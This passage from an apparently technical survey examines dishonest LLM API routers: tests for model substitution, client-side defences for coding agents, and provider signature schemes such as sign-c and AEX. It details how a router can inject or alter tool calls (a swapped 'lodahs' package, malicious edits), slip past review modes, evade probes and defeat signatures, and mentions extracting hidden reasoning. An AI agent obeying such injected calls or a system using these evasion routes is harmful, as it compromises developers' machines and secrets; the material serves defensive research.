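KBF has the opposite weakness. It flagged none of nine hosts that served quantized versions of a model, so a customer who paid for full precision can't use a pass to confirm they received it. Its questions also go out of date. After 179 days, 10 of 11 services still matched their recorded answers, but GLM-5's mismatches had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, so a tester using the old answers would have wrongly accused honest sellers of GLM-5.

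### One-word answers as fingerprints

Language models are bad at choosing randomly. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. His test uses ten such tasks, including colours, animals and coin flips, in four languages. For each task in each language, a program compares the router's distribution of answers with the trusted distribution using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The program averages the results and accepts the router's claim if the average is below a threshold.

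Across 165 models, the full set of tasks had an equal error rate of 7.3%. This means that, at a certain threshold, the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of honest services and wrongly accepts the same share of impostors. A quick version with about 120 questions had an error rate of 10.6%.

With those error rates, a single flag doesn't show that a service substitutes models. If 50 of 1,000 services did, the full test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 honest ones, so most of the flags would be wrong. But a 240-question version costs from hundredths of a cent to a few cents, so a tester can run it often and use a better test on the services it flags.

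The method does not work on models that always reason before answering, because their answers don't come straight from the model's first guess. Bruckner had to exclude such models, along with some flagship chat services that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce one visible word. Many of the expensive models that a seller would most like to replace are probably of this kind.

### When only some answers come from another model

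A router that cheats carefully would replace only a fraction of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for estimating that fraction. IRIS also requests random digits and strings, but it first trains a classifier on replies from the claimed model and from likely substitutes. It counts a reply as a "tell" if it looks very unlike the claimed model's.

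Suppose 5% of honest replies and 65% of the substitute's replies are tells. If 23% of a router's replies are tells, the replaced share is (23 − 5)/(65 − 5), or 30%. If the substitute is not in the tester's collection, the tester does not know the 65% figure and can calculate only a lower limit on the replaced share.

The number of questions needed depends on how distinctive the substitute model is. If honest replies almost never showed a particular sign of the substitute, one reply with that sign would be enough to flag the router. In that case, if 65% of the substitute's replies showed the sign, 47 questions would give a 95% chance of catching a router that replaced a tenth of its answers, and 93 would give the same chance if it replaced a twentieth. When the two models' replies overlap heavily, halving the replaced share roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

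In the main experiment, a test with 80 questions detected a 30% replacement 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. That average covers 218 of 272 pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues excluded the other 54 pairs as too hard to tell apart, and many of those were closely related models.

Wu and colleagues measured how partial replacement affected their own test, which counts correct answers to 25 questions asked five times each. They mixed real answers from the official models with answers from cheaper ones and ran the test on 1,000 simulated routers for each mixture. The table shows how often the test flagged a router.

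| Model the customer ordered | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

The test always detected Haiku when it replaced a quarter of Opus's answers, but almost never detected Luna when it replaced a quarter of Astra's. The researchers describe these detection rates as optimistic because they chose the questions using answers from the same substitutes. A substitute they had not planned for might be harder to detect.

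### Why close relatives are hard to tell apart

In this kind of test, replacing some of a model's answers with another model's should change the score by the gap between the two models' scores multiplied by the share of answers replaced. When Luna answered everything, the score usually fell by less than 20 points. Replacing a quarter of the answers would therefore usually lower it by less than five points, or about six more wrong answers out of 125. Even the official Astra's score varied by four points between collections.

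The choice of questions also made Luna harder to detect. A question qualified if at least two of three cheap models usually failed it, so Luna could have answered every question correctly as long as the other two models usually failed. Luna's training data is more recent than Astra's, so questions about recent events are useless for detecting it.

Related models can share the output patterns that a fingerprint relies on, because they often share training data and makers sometimes train one model from another. Bruckner found that Cogito v2.1, which its maker built from a DeepSeek model, gave one-word answers closest to DeepSeek's. Tests by Gao and colleagues detected every swap between unrelated models with 100% power, but the power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. A cheaper model from the same family is also an obvious substitute, since customers are less likely to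 notice it.

KBF can still detect some substitutions within a model family. It caught all 12 in which the substitute was cheaper or similarly priced, provided the router replaced every answer. It has more trouble when the substitute is stronger, because a stronger model can reproduce many of a weaker one's answers. All 13 of its misses across the full set of pairings were upgrades of this kind, which few customers would complain about. KBF is also less likely to catch a router that replaces only some answers. In replays of recorded answers, two rounds of questions had a 95% chance of catching a budget substitute only once it supplied between 15% and 34% of the answers.

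### How many probes a rare alteration needs

A router that tampers with commands can do it far less often and still cause serious harm. Suppose it alters one response in 1,000, at random. The chance that *n* independent probes all come back clean is 0.999ⁿ, or about 37% for 1,000 probes. A tester needs about 3,000 probes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one alteration. A customer whose agent receives 1,000 tool calls through this router has about a 63% chance of running at least one altered command.

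Wu and colleagues found no code injection in 3,332 replies, and the same calculation gives their upper limit of 0.09% on the true rate. At that rate, all 3,332 replies would be clean about 5% of the time, since 0.9991 to the power of 3,332 is about 0.05. At any higher rate, that result would be even less likely. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean replies.

The 0.09% limit applies to the pooled replies from all the routers. The 20 routers supplied an average of about 167 replies each, and 167 clean replies from one router only rule out alteration rates above about 1.8%. If the reviewers caught only half of any alterations, the pooled limit would double to 0.18%.

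The limit also applies only to short requests without secrets, like those the researchers sent. A router that attacked every long session containing a cloud password, and nothing else, would have returned clean replies to all 3,332 requests, and would have done so even if the researchers had sent 30,000.

### How a dishonest router can pass

A router that recognises a tester's questions can send them to the real model and other customers' questions to a cheaper one. Test designers try to prevent this. KBF's questions can be replaced with new ones, and a user can even put them to a coding agent inside its normal session. Bruckner argues that a request for a random colour looks innocent and that a tester can reword it endlessly, though he left an experiment on rewording to future work. Several hundred one-word questions would surely look odd from an account that otherwise sends only code. Fang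 and colleagues acknowledge that KBF offers no security against a router that recognises every probe.

Sellers can also train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one's fingerprint, using a method such as GhostPrint, which Wu and colleagues cite. The imitation only has to match the real model on the kinds of question that testers ask, so the threat remains even if Bruckner is right that matching it on every everyday question would more or less require running the real model.

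None of these tests protects a tool call, even when its result is accurate. Luo and colleagues point out that a router can alter a command and have the genuine model rewrite only the text around it, so the writing style doesn't reveal the change.

For closed models, every test that works at all needs replies from the official model or another trusted source. Customers who use a reseller because the provider does not serve their country cannot easily get those replies, so someone else would have to run the tests.

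### What public monitoring could add

A public monitor could collect official answers once and use them to test many routers on the same day, which would spread the cost and help customers who have no official access. Sites that rank routers already exist, but Wu and colleagues found that the descriptions they reviewed lacked the validation data and false-alarm rates needed to treat a score as proof of a model's identity.

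Repeated tests can catch a router that changes, as one of the full-price routers in that study apparently did within three weeks. They can also build up evidence of small differences. By a standard sample-size calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 97% to 92% takes about 320 answers from each service being compared, or between two and three rounds of the size Wu and colleagues used. The customer would need new questions each time, because repeated answers to the same question tend to share the same errors.

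False alarms also build up with repeated testing. If a test wrongly flags an honest router 5% of the time, running it weekly gives a 93% chance of flagging that router at least once in a year. A monitor would have to use a stricter threshold or publish a flag only after it had recurred, with fresh official answers for each round.

Monitors could buy access through ordinary accounts in several countries, which would make them harder to single out. An operator trying to pass their tests would then have to serve the real model to many more customers, and would save less by cheating. Customers could also pool their probes for altered commands. A hundred customers sending 30 probes each would reach the 3,000 needed to find a router that alters one response in 1,000 at random, but if the router were attacking somebody else, they would probably all see clean replies.

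## What can the agent's own software block?

Unlike any outside test, the client sees every tool call before running it, including one that a router has altered for that customer alone. It can refuse the call, ask the developer about it, or run it where it can do little damage. But the client receives only the router's copy of each reply, so it can't compare a command with the one the model wrote.

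### Three defences against synthetic attacks

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a client can use without help from the router or the provider. They generated the attacks and the harmless commands with scripts, so the results may not carry over to real routers.

A policy gate checks each shell command against lists of approved websites and packages, and blocks downloads and installations from anywhere else. According to Crosley, the gate stopped all 500 samples of ordinary payload injection and all 500 swapped packages. It also blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, all of them downloads from mirror sites missing from the list. A developer can fix this by adding the sites.

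The gate did well because those attacks were not designed to follow its rules. When the researchers tried attacks that stayed within the rules, every one got through. They still call the gate the strongest control a client can use today, but only as a coarse filter. Crosley also noticed that one part of the paper describes a gate with no package list, and such a gate would miss swapped packages.

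Anomaly screening scores each tool call on signs such as risky shell patterns and random-looking arguments. It flagged 89.0% of the ordinary injections, 50.0% of the swapped packages and 50.9% of the conditional attacks, along with 6.7% of harmless calls. If a router altered one call in 1,000, the developer would get about 67 false alarms for each altered call, and might still miss the altered one. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless calls, screening caught 43.5% of ordinary injections and almost no swapped packages.

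An append-only log doesn't block attacks, but it lets the customer work out after an incident which sessions and credentials a bad router handled. It records each request and reply, the router's address and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the raw response. Each entry took about 1.26 kilobytes in the tests. Entries would be much larger for a coding agent that resends a long history with every request, unless the log stored only the new part.

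Customers who use their own provider key could also compare the log with the provider's usage records. Luo and colleagues point out that a router roughly doubles a turn's token use if it has the model rewrite the text around an altered command.

None of the three defences hides secrets from the router. Xie and colleagues note that checking replies can't protect a password the agent has already sent in a request.

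### Four coding agents and 400 malicious calls

Fu and colleagues tested what real coding agents do with altered replies. They recorded agents working on three bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, then replayed the recorded replies through their own router with one malicious tool call inserted at a random turn. The other replies stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute any change in behaviour to the inserted call.

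The researchers wrote 400 malicious calls by hand, 100 for each of four aims: running hostile code, planting bugs, leaking private data and compromising the software supply chain. Testing each call on three tasks made 1,200 runs per configuration. The router replaced the whole reply, inserted a call into it, or inserted a call and rewrote the explanation to match. In the subtlest version, a model regenerated the reply so that the added call blended in.

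They measured the share of malicious calls that the client refused to run:

defence success rate = malicious calls denied / malicious calls inserted.

The rate was 0% for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, whichever way the call arrived. That is unsurprising in the first set of runs, where all four agents were set to act without asking. But the rate was also 0% in more cautious settings:

- Claude Code's plan, accept-edits and auto modes
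- Codex's Auto mode
- Cursor's Auto-review mode
- OpenCode's Plan mode

According to Fu and colleagues, Claude Code's plan mode told the model not to change anything, but the router added its call after the model had replied. They also note that the modes with automatic review sent their review requests through the same router, which could tamper with those requests too.

Changing the model didn't help either. With Claude Code as the agent, the rate stayed at 0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. The agent's success at its real task fell by less than one percentage point with the DeepSeek models and by about seven with the other two.

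The study did not test human approval. The researchers wanted to measure automated behaviour, so they left out Claude Code's Manual mode, in which a person approves most actions. The results therefore don't show that human approval is useless. They also can't support a claim in *Router-Side Injection*, a guide to Codex's settings, that human approval catches calls that automated checks miss, though that may well be true.

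Claude Code's current behaviour may also differ from what the researchers tested. Anthropic's documentation now describes plan mode as blocking edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, is now the default starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. When a customer uses a gateway, Claude Code by default requests this review from the server as part of its model calls, and the verdict comes back through the gateway. If the server is reviewing the session but no readable verdict arrives for an action, Claude Code denies the action. This is a sensible way to handle a faulty gateway, but the customer still has to trust the gateway to deliver the verdict unchanged.

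### Adding an allowlist or a separate reviewer

Fu and colleagues then gave Claude Code either an allowlist of websites and packages or a separate model to act as a reviewer. The client contacted the reviewer through its official address, so the router could not interfere with the review.

| Defence | Malicious calls blocked when the router replaced the whole reply | Malicious calls blocked with the other three methods | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked calls |
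|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 30.8% to 44.1% | 29.7% to 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as reviewer | 64.4% | 39.8% to 48.3% | 21.1% to 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as reviewer | 62.1% | 39.1% to 42.4% | 9.0% to 14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code as reviewer | 49.9% | 40.3% to 44.4% | 41.0% to 53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus as reviewer | 64.0% | 50.8% to 51.8% | 14.9% to 20.4% |

The allowlist did much worse here than the similar gate that Liu and colleagues tested, mainly because the attacks were different. An allowlist can catch only calls that name an unlisted website or package, so it can miss a call that plants a bug in the developer's own code.

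The reviewers could judge a wider range of calls but never examined file edits, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls. Even a perfect reviewer in this arrangement would therefore have stopped at most about 88% of them. The one-line Django change described earlier was this kind of edit.

The last column of the table gives the share of blocked calls that were harmless. When the router replaced whole replies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 745 malicious calls and 74 harmless ones, so 9.0% of its blocks were mistakes. A false-alarm rate would be the share of all harmless calls that were blocked, so the 9.0% isn't comparable with the gate's 1.0%. The harmless calls also came from recordings of only three tasks, and a few repeated commands may account for many of the mistakes.

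### Why a check of content cannot establish origin

Luo and colleagues tested several content detectors on the code their router had altered. The best was a perplexity filter, which uses a language model to measure how unlikely a text is. With the false-alarm rate held to 5%, it caught 30% of the altered APPS programs and 9% of the altered Django fixes. A classifier built to spot prompt injection caught 2% and 9%, respectively, and fixed policy rules caught none.

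A better detector would help only up to a point. Let *P* be the distribution of commands and edits that the model really produces in some situation, and *Q* the distribution that the router delivers in their place. For any detector that looks only at this content,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The router chooses *Q*, so it can shrink the distance by making changes that look like the model's usual output. It cannot always do this and still cause the intended harm, which is why content checks catch some attacks.

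A detector that finds security flaws is useful whether the model or the router wrote them. But finding a flaw doesn't show which one wrote it, because models write insecure code too. `npm install lodash` is also the same text from either source. To establish origin, the client needs something the router cannot forge, such as a provider signature.

Defences built against prompt injection have a similar limit, and some make the agent much less useful. Luo and colleagues tested several on the AgentDojo tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Without a defence, the router's attack worked 74.6% of the time, and the agent completed 87.2% of its tasks when it wasn't attacked. Two light defences, which mark off untrusted text or repeat the user's instructions, cut the attack's success to about 52%, but the agent then completed only about 70% of its tasks. A stricter design called CaMeL, which separates the agent's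 plan from untrusted data, cut the attack's success to about 15%, but the agent completed only 37.9% of its tasks and none of the travel ones. When the researchers adapted the attack, its success rate against CaMeL rose to 50.1%.

### Precautions that still help

Most of what a client can do limits the damage from a breach of neutrality and leaves the breach itself possible.

| Precaution | Main cost | Which of the six properties it protects |
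|---|---|---|
| Permission rules in the client | Upkeep, and some blocked harmless commands | None; limits harm from an altered response |
| Approval for risky commands | Interruptions | Response, but only when the change looks wrong to the person |
| Sandbox | Setup, and trouble with tasks that need wider access | None; limits harm from an altered response |
| Keeping live secrets out of prompts | Setup, and some tasks the agent can no longer do | None; limits the loss if data goes astray |
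| Naming the host | More failed requests, and less choice of price | Route, and partly data and model, if the router obeys |
| Direct connection | Separate accounts and no shared fallback | Request, response and route; for the model, data and bill, the customer must still trust the provider |

Permission rules work best when the client enforces them. Anthropic says that Claude Code itself enforces its rules, regardless of the model's reply, and that a rule forbidding an action applies even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Fu and colleagues compared the agents' built-in modes but did not test a developer's own list of forbidden commands. Such a list would stop some altered calls, but Anthropic warns that rules based on a command's text are "fragile", because a differently written command can run the same program.

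A developer can write a stricter check as a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call. Crosley warns that a hook does not block the call if it crashes or times out, and that a mistyped file path turns the hook off without any error. Anyone who relies on a hook should therefore test that it refuses a forbidden command.

Approving every command takes time, and most of the Codex sessions that reached the decoy routers ran with approval turned off. A faster compromise is to require approval only for a list of commands that download, install or publish something. Claude Code still shows an approval prompt for actions on such a list when it is in auto mode.

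A sandbox restricts which files a command can change and which servers it can contact, however the command is written, so it stops hostile programs more reliably than a text rule does. It does little to stop bad edits to the project's own code, because the agent needs permission to write there.

Secrets need separate precautions. *The Cost of Proxies* recommends moving keys into a secrets manager, because coding agents often read settings files that contain them. *Router-Side Injection* describes a Codex setting that hides environment variables from the agent's commands if their names contain words such as "SECRET" or "TOKEN". If a task needs a credential, giving it narrow permissions limits the damage if it is stolen, and the customer can replace it if they later doubt the router.

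Naming a host limits where a request goes only if the router follows the instruction. OpenRouter offers an optional record of how it handled a request, but its *Router Metadata* warns developers not to build production tools around the record's format yet, because the format may change at any time.

Developers can avoid the router for sensitive work by connecting directly to a provider. Their organisation then loses automatic fallback to other companies' models and the convenience of keeping provider keys on one server and giving developers only gateway credentials. For customers who have direct access, *Router-Side Injection* suggests two Codex profiles, one that connects directly for sensitive projects and one that uses a router for experiments. Codex also ignores a provider address set in a project's own configuration file, so a downloaded project cannot use that file to send the agent's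 traffic through a router the developer didn't choose.

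## Could model providers sign their responses?

A provider could attach a digital signature to each reply so that the client can tell whether a router has altered it. The provider computes the signature from the reply with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a router changes the reply, the check fails, and the router cannot make a new valid signature without the private key.

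Email already uses signatures this way. A message may cross several servers that its sender doesn't control, and any of them could alter it. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a standard from 2011, the sender's mail server signs the body and selected headers, and the receiving server looks up the public key under the sender's domain name to check the signature. The servers in between can still read the message, and they can add their own delivery headers because the signature doesn't cover those. But a mailing list that adds a footer to the body usually breaks the signature.

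A newer standard, HTTP Message Signatures, lets the signer choose which parts of a web request or response the signature covers. The two main proposals for signing a language model's responses, sign-c and AEX, are modeled on both standards.

### Why signing every byte fails

Routers seldom pass on the exact bytes they receive. A program that reads JSON and writes it out again may change the spacing or the order of the fields, as in these two versions of one tool call:

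`{"name": "bash", "input": {"command": "npm install lodash"}}`

`{"input":{"command":"npm install lodash"},"name":"bash"}`

Two versions of a reply can differ in their bytes and still make a client run the same command, but a signature over one version fails on the other. If clients kept rejecting legitimate replies, customers would soon turn off the signature check.

Luo and colleagues, who designed sign-c, tested signatures covering different amounts of each reply on 439 pairs of original and altered replies from the APPS programming problems. Signatures that left out the part the client executes detected no tampering. Signatures that also covered the model's explanatory text rejected every reformatted reply. A signature over the raw bytes failed as soon as a router reordered a field. The researchers argue that HTTP Message Signatures would have the same problem with tool calls.

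### How sign-c works

The design adds two small programs. A signer runs at the provider, and a "shim" runs on the user's machine between the agent and the router. The agent and the model's API don't change.

When the model replies, the signer first reduces the reply to a standard form, written κ(*c*). This keeps the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, a field that says why the model stopped. The signer then builds a short record

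*b* = ⟨ *s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*)) ⟩

and signs it. Here *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn within it, *q* is the request, and H is a hash function. The signature σ travels with the reply through the router.

The shim receives a reply containing *c′*, which may or may not equal *c*. It reduces *c′* to the standard form itself, and passes the tool call to the agent only if

Vrfy(*b*, σ) = 1 and *b* = ⟨ *s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c′*)) ⟩.

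The left-hand condition is that the provider's public key confirms the signature on *b*. The right-hand condition is that *b* describes the reply that arrived, in answer to the request the shim sent.

Suppose the model calls the `bash` tool with `npm install lodash`, and the hash of the standard form begins 3f9c. The router changes the package name to `lodahs`. The shim hashes what it received and gets a value beginning b204. This doesn't match the 3f9c in the signed record, so the shim rejects the reply and reports that the command was changed. If the router had only reordered the fields, the standard form and its hash would have stayed the same, and the install would have gone ahead.

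The router could put b204 into the record, but then the signature would fail. It could reuse a genuine signature on `npm install lodahs` from an earlier conversation, but that record would have the wrong session and turn. It could also use its own account to ask the same model for that exact command, and the provider would sign the response. But the hash of the request wouldn't match, because the router's request differs from the customer's.

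That defence depends on what κ keeps when it reduces a request. Luo and colleagues specify only that it keeps tool calls and the finish reason. If κ dropped the user's instructions, a router could rewrite them, get a harmful command from the real model, and deliver it with a valid signature. κ therefore has to keep the instructions and the tool descriptions.

The shim also signs each outgoing request so that the provider can refuse an altered one. An optional layer encrypts the message body between the shim and the signer. With encryption on, the router can still read the model's name but not the prompt. It also can't filter out passwords, translate formats or add retrieved passages, so customers who use a router for those services couldn't use the encryption.

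### How the client notices a missing signature

A router that cannot forge a signature might delete it to make the response look like it came from a provider that doesn't sign. The shim therefore needs a list of the providers that sign, with their public keys, beforehand, and it can't get this list from the router.

If the shim can reach the provider directly, it fetches the key and signing policy from the provider's website. If all its traffic must go through the router, the key and policy come built into the shim, much as browsers come with a list of sites they open only over an encrypted connection. Once the shim has this "pinned" policy, it treats an unsigned reply from that provider as a failure. The router can still block all traffic, but the customer would notice.

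Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some resellers supply the client software as well as the access, and that a reseller who also supplied the shim could build in its own key. The shim would therefore have to come from someone other than the reseller.

Pinning also makes fallback harder. If a router switched to a backup host, the reply would be signed with a different key or not signed at all, and the shim would reject it. The client would need the keys of every host it was willing to use, which is manageable for three companies but awkward for the dozens of hosts a large aggregator might choose from.

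### What the test on new-api covered

Luo and colleagues ran sign-c on new-api, the open-source router program, using their own signer in place of a provider's. The shim rejected every altered reply, including 353 from APPS and 58 from the Django bug fixes. On the AgentDojo tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 74.6% to zero. The shim accepted all 694 unaltered AgentDojo replies they checked.

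The agent completed 80.9% of its AgentDojo tasks with sign-c, compared with 87.2% with neither sign-c nor an attack. The difference was about five tasks out of 97, four of them in the Slack group. The shim didn't reject any honest replies, so the drop is probably ordinary variation between runs.

The signing, checking and encryption added 2.97 milliseconds to a typical call. The model took a median of 17.8 seconds to respond, so the researchers put the overhead at 0.0167%. For a model that answered in one second, the same work would add about 0.3%, which is too little to notice.

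The finding of no false rejections covers only reordered fields and changed spacing on one router program. Luo and colleagues say that they did not test replies reassembled from a stream or converted from one provider's format to another's, though routers routinely do both. Conversion looks like the harder case. For instance, Anthropic marks a reply that ends in a tool call with the finish reason `tool_use`, while OpenAI's chat format uses `tool_calls`, so κ would have to treat the two as equal without ignoring changes that matter.

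Their attack tests also did not include swapped packages. The `lodahs` example follows from the design, since a package name is part of a tool call's arguments.

sign-c deliberately leaves the explanatory text unsigned. A router could therefore add a sentence telling the developer to paste a certain command into a terminal, and the signature would still check out. Some agents run code that the model writes in the body of its answer instead of in a tool call, and for those κ would have to cover the body too.

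### AEX and the signing of whole replies

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes signing much more. The provider adds one field to its JSON reply, containing a signed statement that this reply answers this request. Guan calls the statement an attestation, but it needs no special hardware. AEX handles reordered fields with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a published standard that always writes the same data as the same bytes.

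The statement contains a hash of the request and a hash of the reply, which Guan calls commitments. The client chooses how much of its request to commit to:

- the whole request
- everything except certain named top-level fields, such as a tracking number that a company's gateway adds
- only certain named top-level fields

With the last option, the commitment also records which of the named fields were absent. If a client lists `tools` as a protected field but offers none, and a router adds one, the request no longer matches the commitment. The client can also include a random number so that someone who sees the hash of a short request can't work out the request by hashing guesses.

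Many replies arrive as a stream of small pieces, and signing each piece separately would let a router drop or rearrange them. AEX links them in a hash chain instead. Let *Cᵢ* be the *i*-th piece, *r* the commitment to the client's request, and *e* the commitment to the request as the model received it, which equals *r* if nobody changed anything. With ‖ for joining data end to end,

*Hᵢ* = SHA-256( label ‖ *i* ‖ JCS(*Cᵢ*) )

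chain₀ = SHA-256( label ‖ *r* ‖ *e* )

chain*ᵢ* = SHA-256( chain*ᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *Hᵢ* )

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the labels are fixed strings that stop anyone from passing off one kind of hash as another. After the last piece, *n*, the provider signs chain*ₙ*.

If a command arrives in three pieces, "npm", " install" and " lodash", then chain₃ depends on all three, their order and the request. If a router replaces, drops, reorders or merges pieces, the final value changes. If it cuts the stream short, the final signature never arrives. The provider can also sign intermediate values as checkpoints, so a client that loses its connection can still verify the pieces up to the last checkpoint. An agent should not run a tool call until a valid signature covers all of it, because "rm -r ./build" could be cut short to "rm -r ./".

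### Receipts for permitted changes

AEX lets routers make agreed changes if they sign receipts for them. Suppose a company's gateway adds house rules to each request. It signs a receipt containing commitments to the request before and after the change, and a label for the kind of change. Several routers can each add a receipt, and the client checks that the sequence starts at its own request and ends at the one the provider answered. Receipts for replies work the same way in the other direction, beginning with the provider's signature on its original output.

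A receipt identifies who made a change but not what changed. The client gets only a hash of the provider's original reply, and Guan says that AEX does not prove that an accepted change was correct or reasonable. A router that the client trusts to reformat replies could replace `lodash` with `lodahs` in a command, label the change as reformatting, and sign a valid receipt. The receipt would be useful evidence in a later dispute, but the command would already have run.

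A client can avoid this by accepting replies signed by the provider alone, with no receipts for changes to the output. It then loses the flexibility that receipts were meant to provide.

| | sign-c | AEX |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider signs | Tool calls and finish reason, tied to the session, turn and request | The complete reply, tied to all or part of the request |
| Reordered fields and spacing | Allowed | Allowed |
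| Changed explanatory text | Allowed, with no notice to the client | Needs a receipt from a router the client trusts |
| Changed tool call | Always rejected | Needs a receipt from a router the client trusts |
| Merged or split pieces of a stream | Allowed by design, but untested | Needs a receipt from a router the client trusts |
| Changed token counts | Allowed, with no notice to the client | Needs a receipt from a router the client trusts |
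| Tested with | Real models and real router software | A simulated provider on one computer |

For an agent that runs commands, sign-c has the better rule, because no router has a legitimate reason to change a package name without the user's agreement. AEX is better for billing disputes and research that depends on the model's exact words. A provider could combine them by signing κ(*c*) separately and using receipts for everything else.

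AEX is also further from use. Guan's prototype passed its 60 automated tests, and all 100 timed runs passed verification, with median checking times between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. But a program returning fixed answers on the same machine stood in for the provider, and nobody has yet shown that two independently written versions of AEX would always produce the same hashes.

### What a valid signature leaves open

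A signature doesn't hide a response's contents, so it would not have protected the AWS keys stolen in the study by Liu and colleagues. Protecting them requires encryption, such as the optional layer in sign-c, which protects the prompt only as far as the provider's signer.

A signature also doesn't show which weights (the trained parameters of a model) produced the answer. If a host runs a heavily quantized version of a model and signs the output, the signature still passes verification. A signature does make it much harder for a router to substitute another company's model, because the router lacks the right key. But it may not reveal a swap between two models from the same company. Luo and colleagues say that a provider needs only one key pair, in which case a cheap model's reply would be signed with the same key as an expensive one's. To catch that swap, the signed request would have to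 include the model's name, as it does in AEX when the client commits to the whole request.

Similarly, AEX would expose a router that inflated the provider's token count, since the signed reply includes the count, but it can't show that the provider counted correctly. Designs in which someone other than the provider signs have the same problem. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes a router that signs each charge from inside protected hardware, but the router calculates the charge from the usage that the provider reports.

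A signature is only as trustworthy as whoever holds the key. LiteLLM's own release pipeline signed the malicious version in October. A provider would also sign a harmful command if its model wrote one, for example after reading hostile instructions on a web page. The client would know where the command came from but would still need its sandbox and permission rules.

### The "signatures" that providers already return

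Anthropic's API output includes a field called `signature`, but it is meant for Anthropic's servers rather than the client. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, the field holds an encrypted copy of the model's full reasoning. The client can't read it and should return it unchanged with the next request, so that Anthropic's servers can check it and the model can continue from where it left off.

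OpenAI and Google have similar fields. OpenAI can return an encrypted version of the reasoning for conversations it does not store. Google's *Thought signatures* documentation describes an encrypted representation of the model's thinking that can accompany text or a function call, Google's term for a tool call. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* page adds that Gemini 3 models reject a follow-up request with an error if a required signature is missing. Of the three providers, Google comes closest to marking a tool call, but its signature is meant to carry the model's reasoning back to Google and gives the client no way to check the command.

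A cryptographer spent a weekend testing the Anthropic and OpenAI fields for the blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Both providers returned an error when any of the encrypted data was altered. Anthropic's field looked like encrypted text with a built-in check that only the key's owner can perform, and the tests found no digital signature in it. Both providers accepted unaltered blocks copied from one account into another, and in one experiment with GPT-5.5, a social security number from the first session appeared in the second.

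Anthropic has since tightened its check. On recent models, a block of reasoning is tied to the system prompt, the tool descriptions and every earlier message, according to Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking*. If any of these changes, the API can refuse the request. The error message usually identifies what changed, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* page. Some models' blocks also work only in the account that produced them or a linked account. The rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models.

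According to a help article also titled *Preserved thinking*, the purpose of this check is to hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's output. People had been editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude print its hidden reasoning. Anthropic did not introduce the check to protect customers from routers.

The check might still catch some careless routers. Lin and colleagues suspected that one router they tested dropped old messages halfway through a conversation to save tokens, which could now trigger an error. A router that added the same hidden instruction to every request would not trigger one, because Anthropic would see a consistent history. A router could also avoid the error by removing the reasoning blocks along with the messages.

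It does even less for tool calls, because Anthropic ties a reasoning block to what came before it, and the tool call comes after. Even if Anthropic compared the returned tool call with its own record, a router that had changed `lodash` to `lodahs` on the way to the client could change it back in the next request, and Anthropic would receive the history it expected. By then the client would have installed `lodahs`. Only a check on the client's side, before the command runs, can prevent this.

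Getting cryptographic data such as these fields through routers intact has also proved hard. LiteLLM reported in February 2026 that conversations failed when it spread their requests across several OpenAI or Azure keys, because the encrypted reasoning from one key did not work with another. Poixe, a Chinese-language router service, describes the same failure and avoids it by removing the encrypted fields. These reports conflict with the blog post, which describes successfully moving OpenAI blocks between accounts, so OpenAI's check may vary with the setup or may have changed. OpenRouter passes Anthropic's errors on to the client and leaves the reasoning blocks in place. A router that strips unfamiliar fields for convenience would probably strip a provider signature too, and a client with a pinned policy would then reject every reply until the router's operator fixed the problem.

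Luo and colleagues wrote in 2026 that providers attach nothing a client could use to verify a reply, and there is no evidence that any provider has since begun signing tool calls. Tool calls in Anthropic's current documentation have an identifier, a name and arguments, but no signature.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a provider could start with one extra header, `X-Model-Signature`, containing a signature over H(κ(*c*)). Taken literally, this would be too weak because the signature would not cover the session, the turn or the request. A router could use its own account to obtain a signed malicious command and deliver it to any customer. The signature would need to cover the full record *b*.

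## Could routers and hosts prove what they run?

Signed replies need the provider's cooperation. A router's operator could act alone by running the message-handling code inside an enclave and proving to each client what code is running there. A host could do the same with the software that runs the model.

### How a sealed program identifies itself

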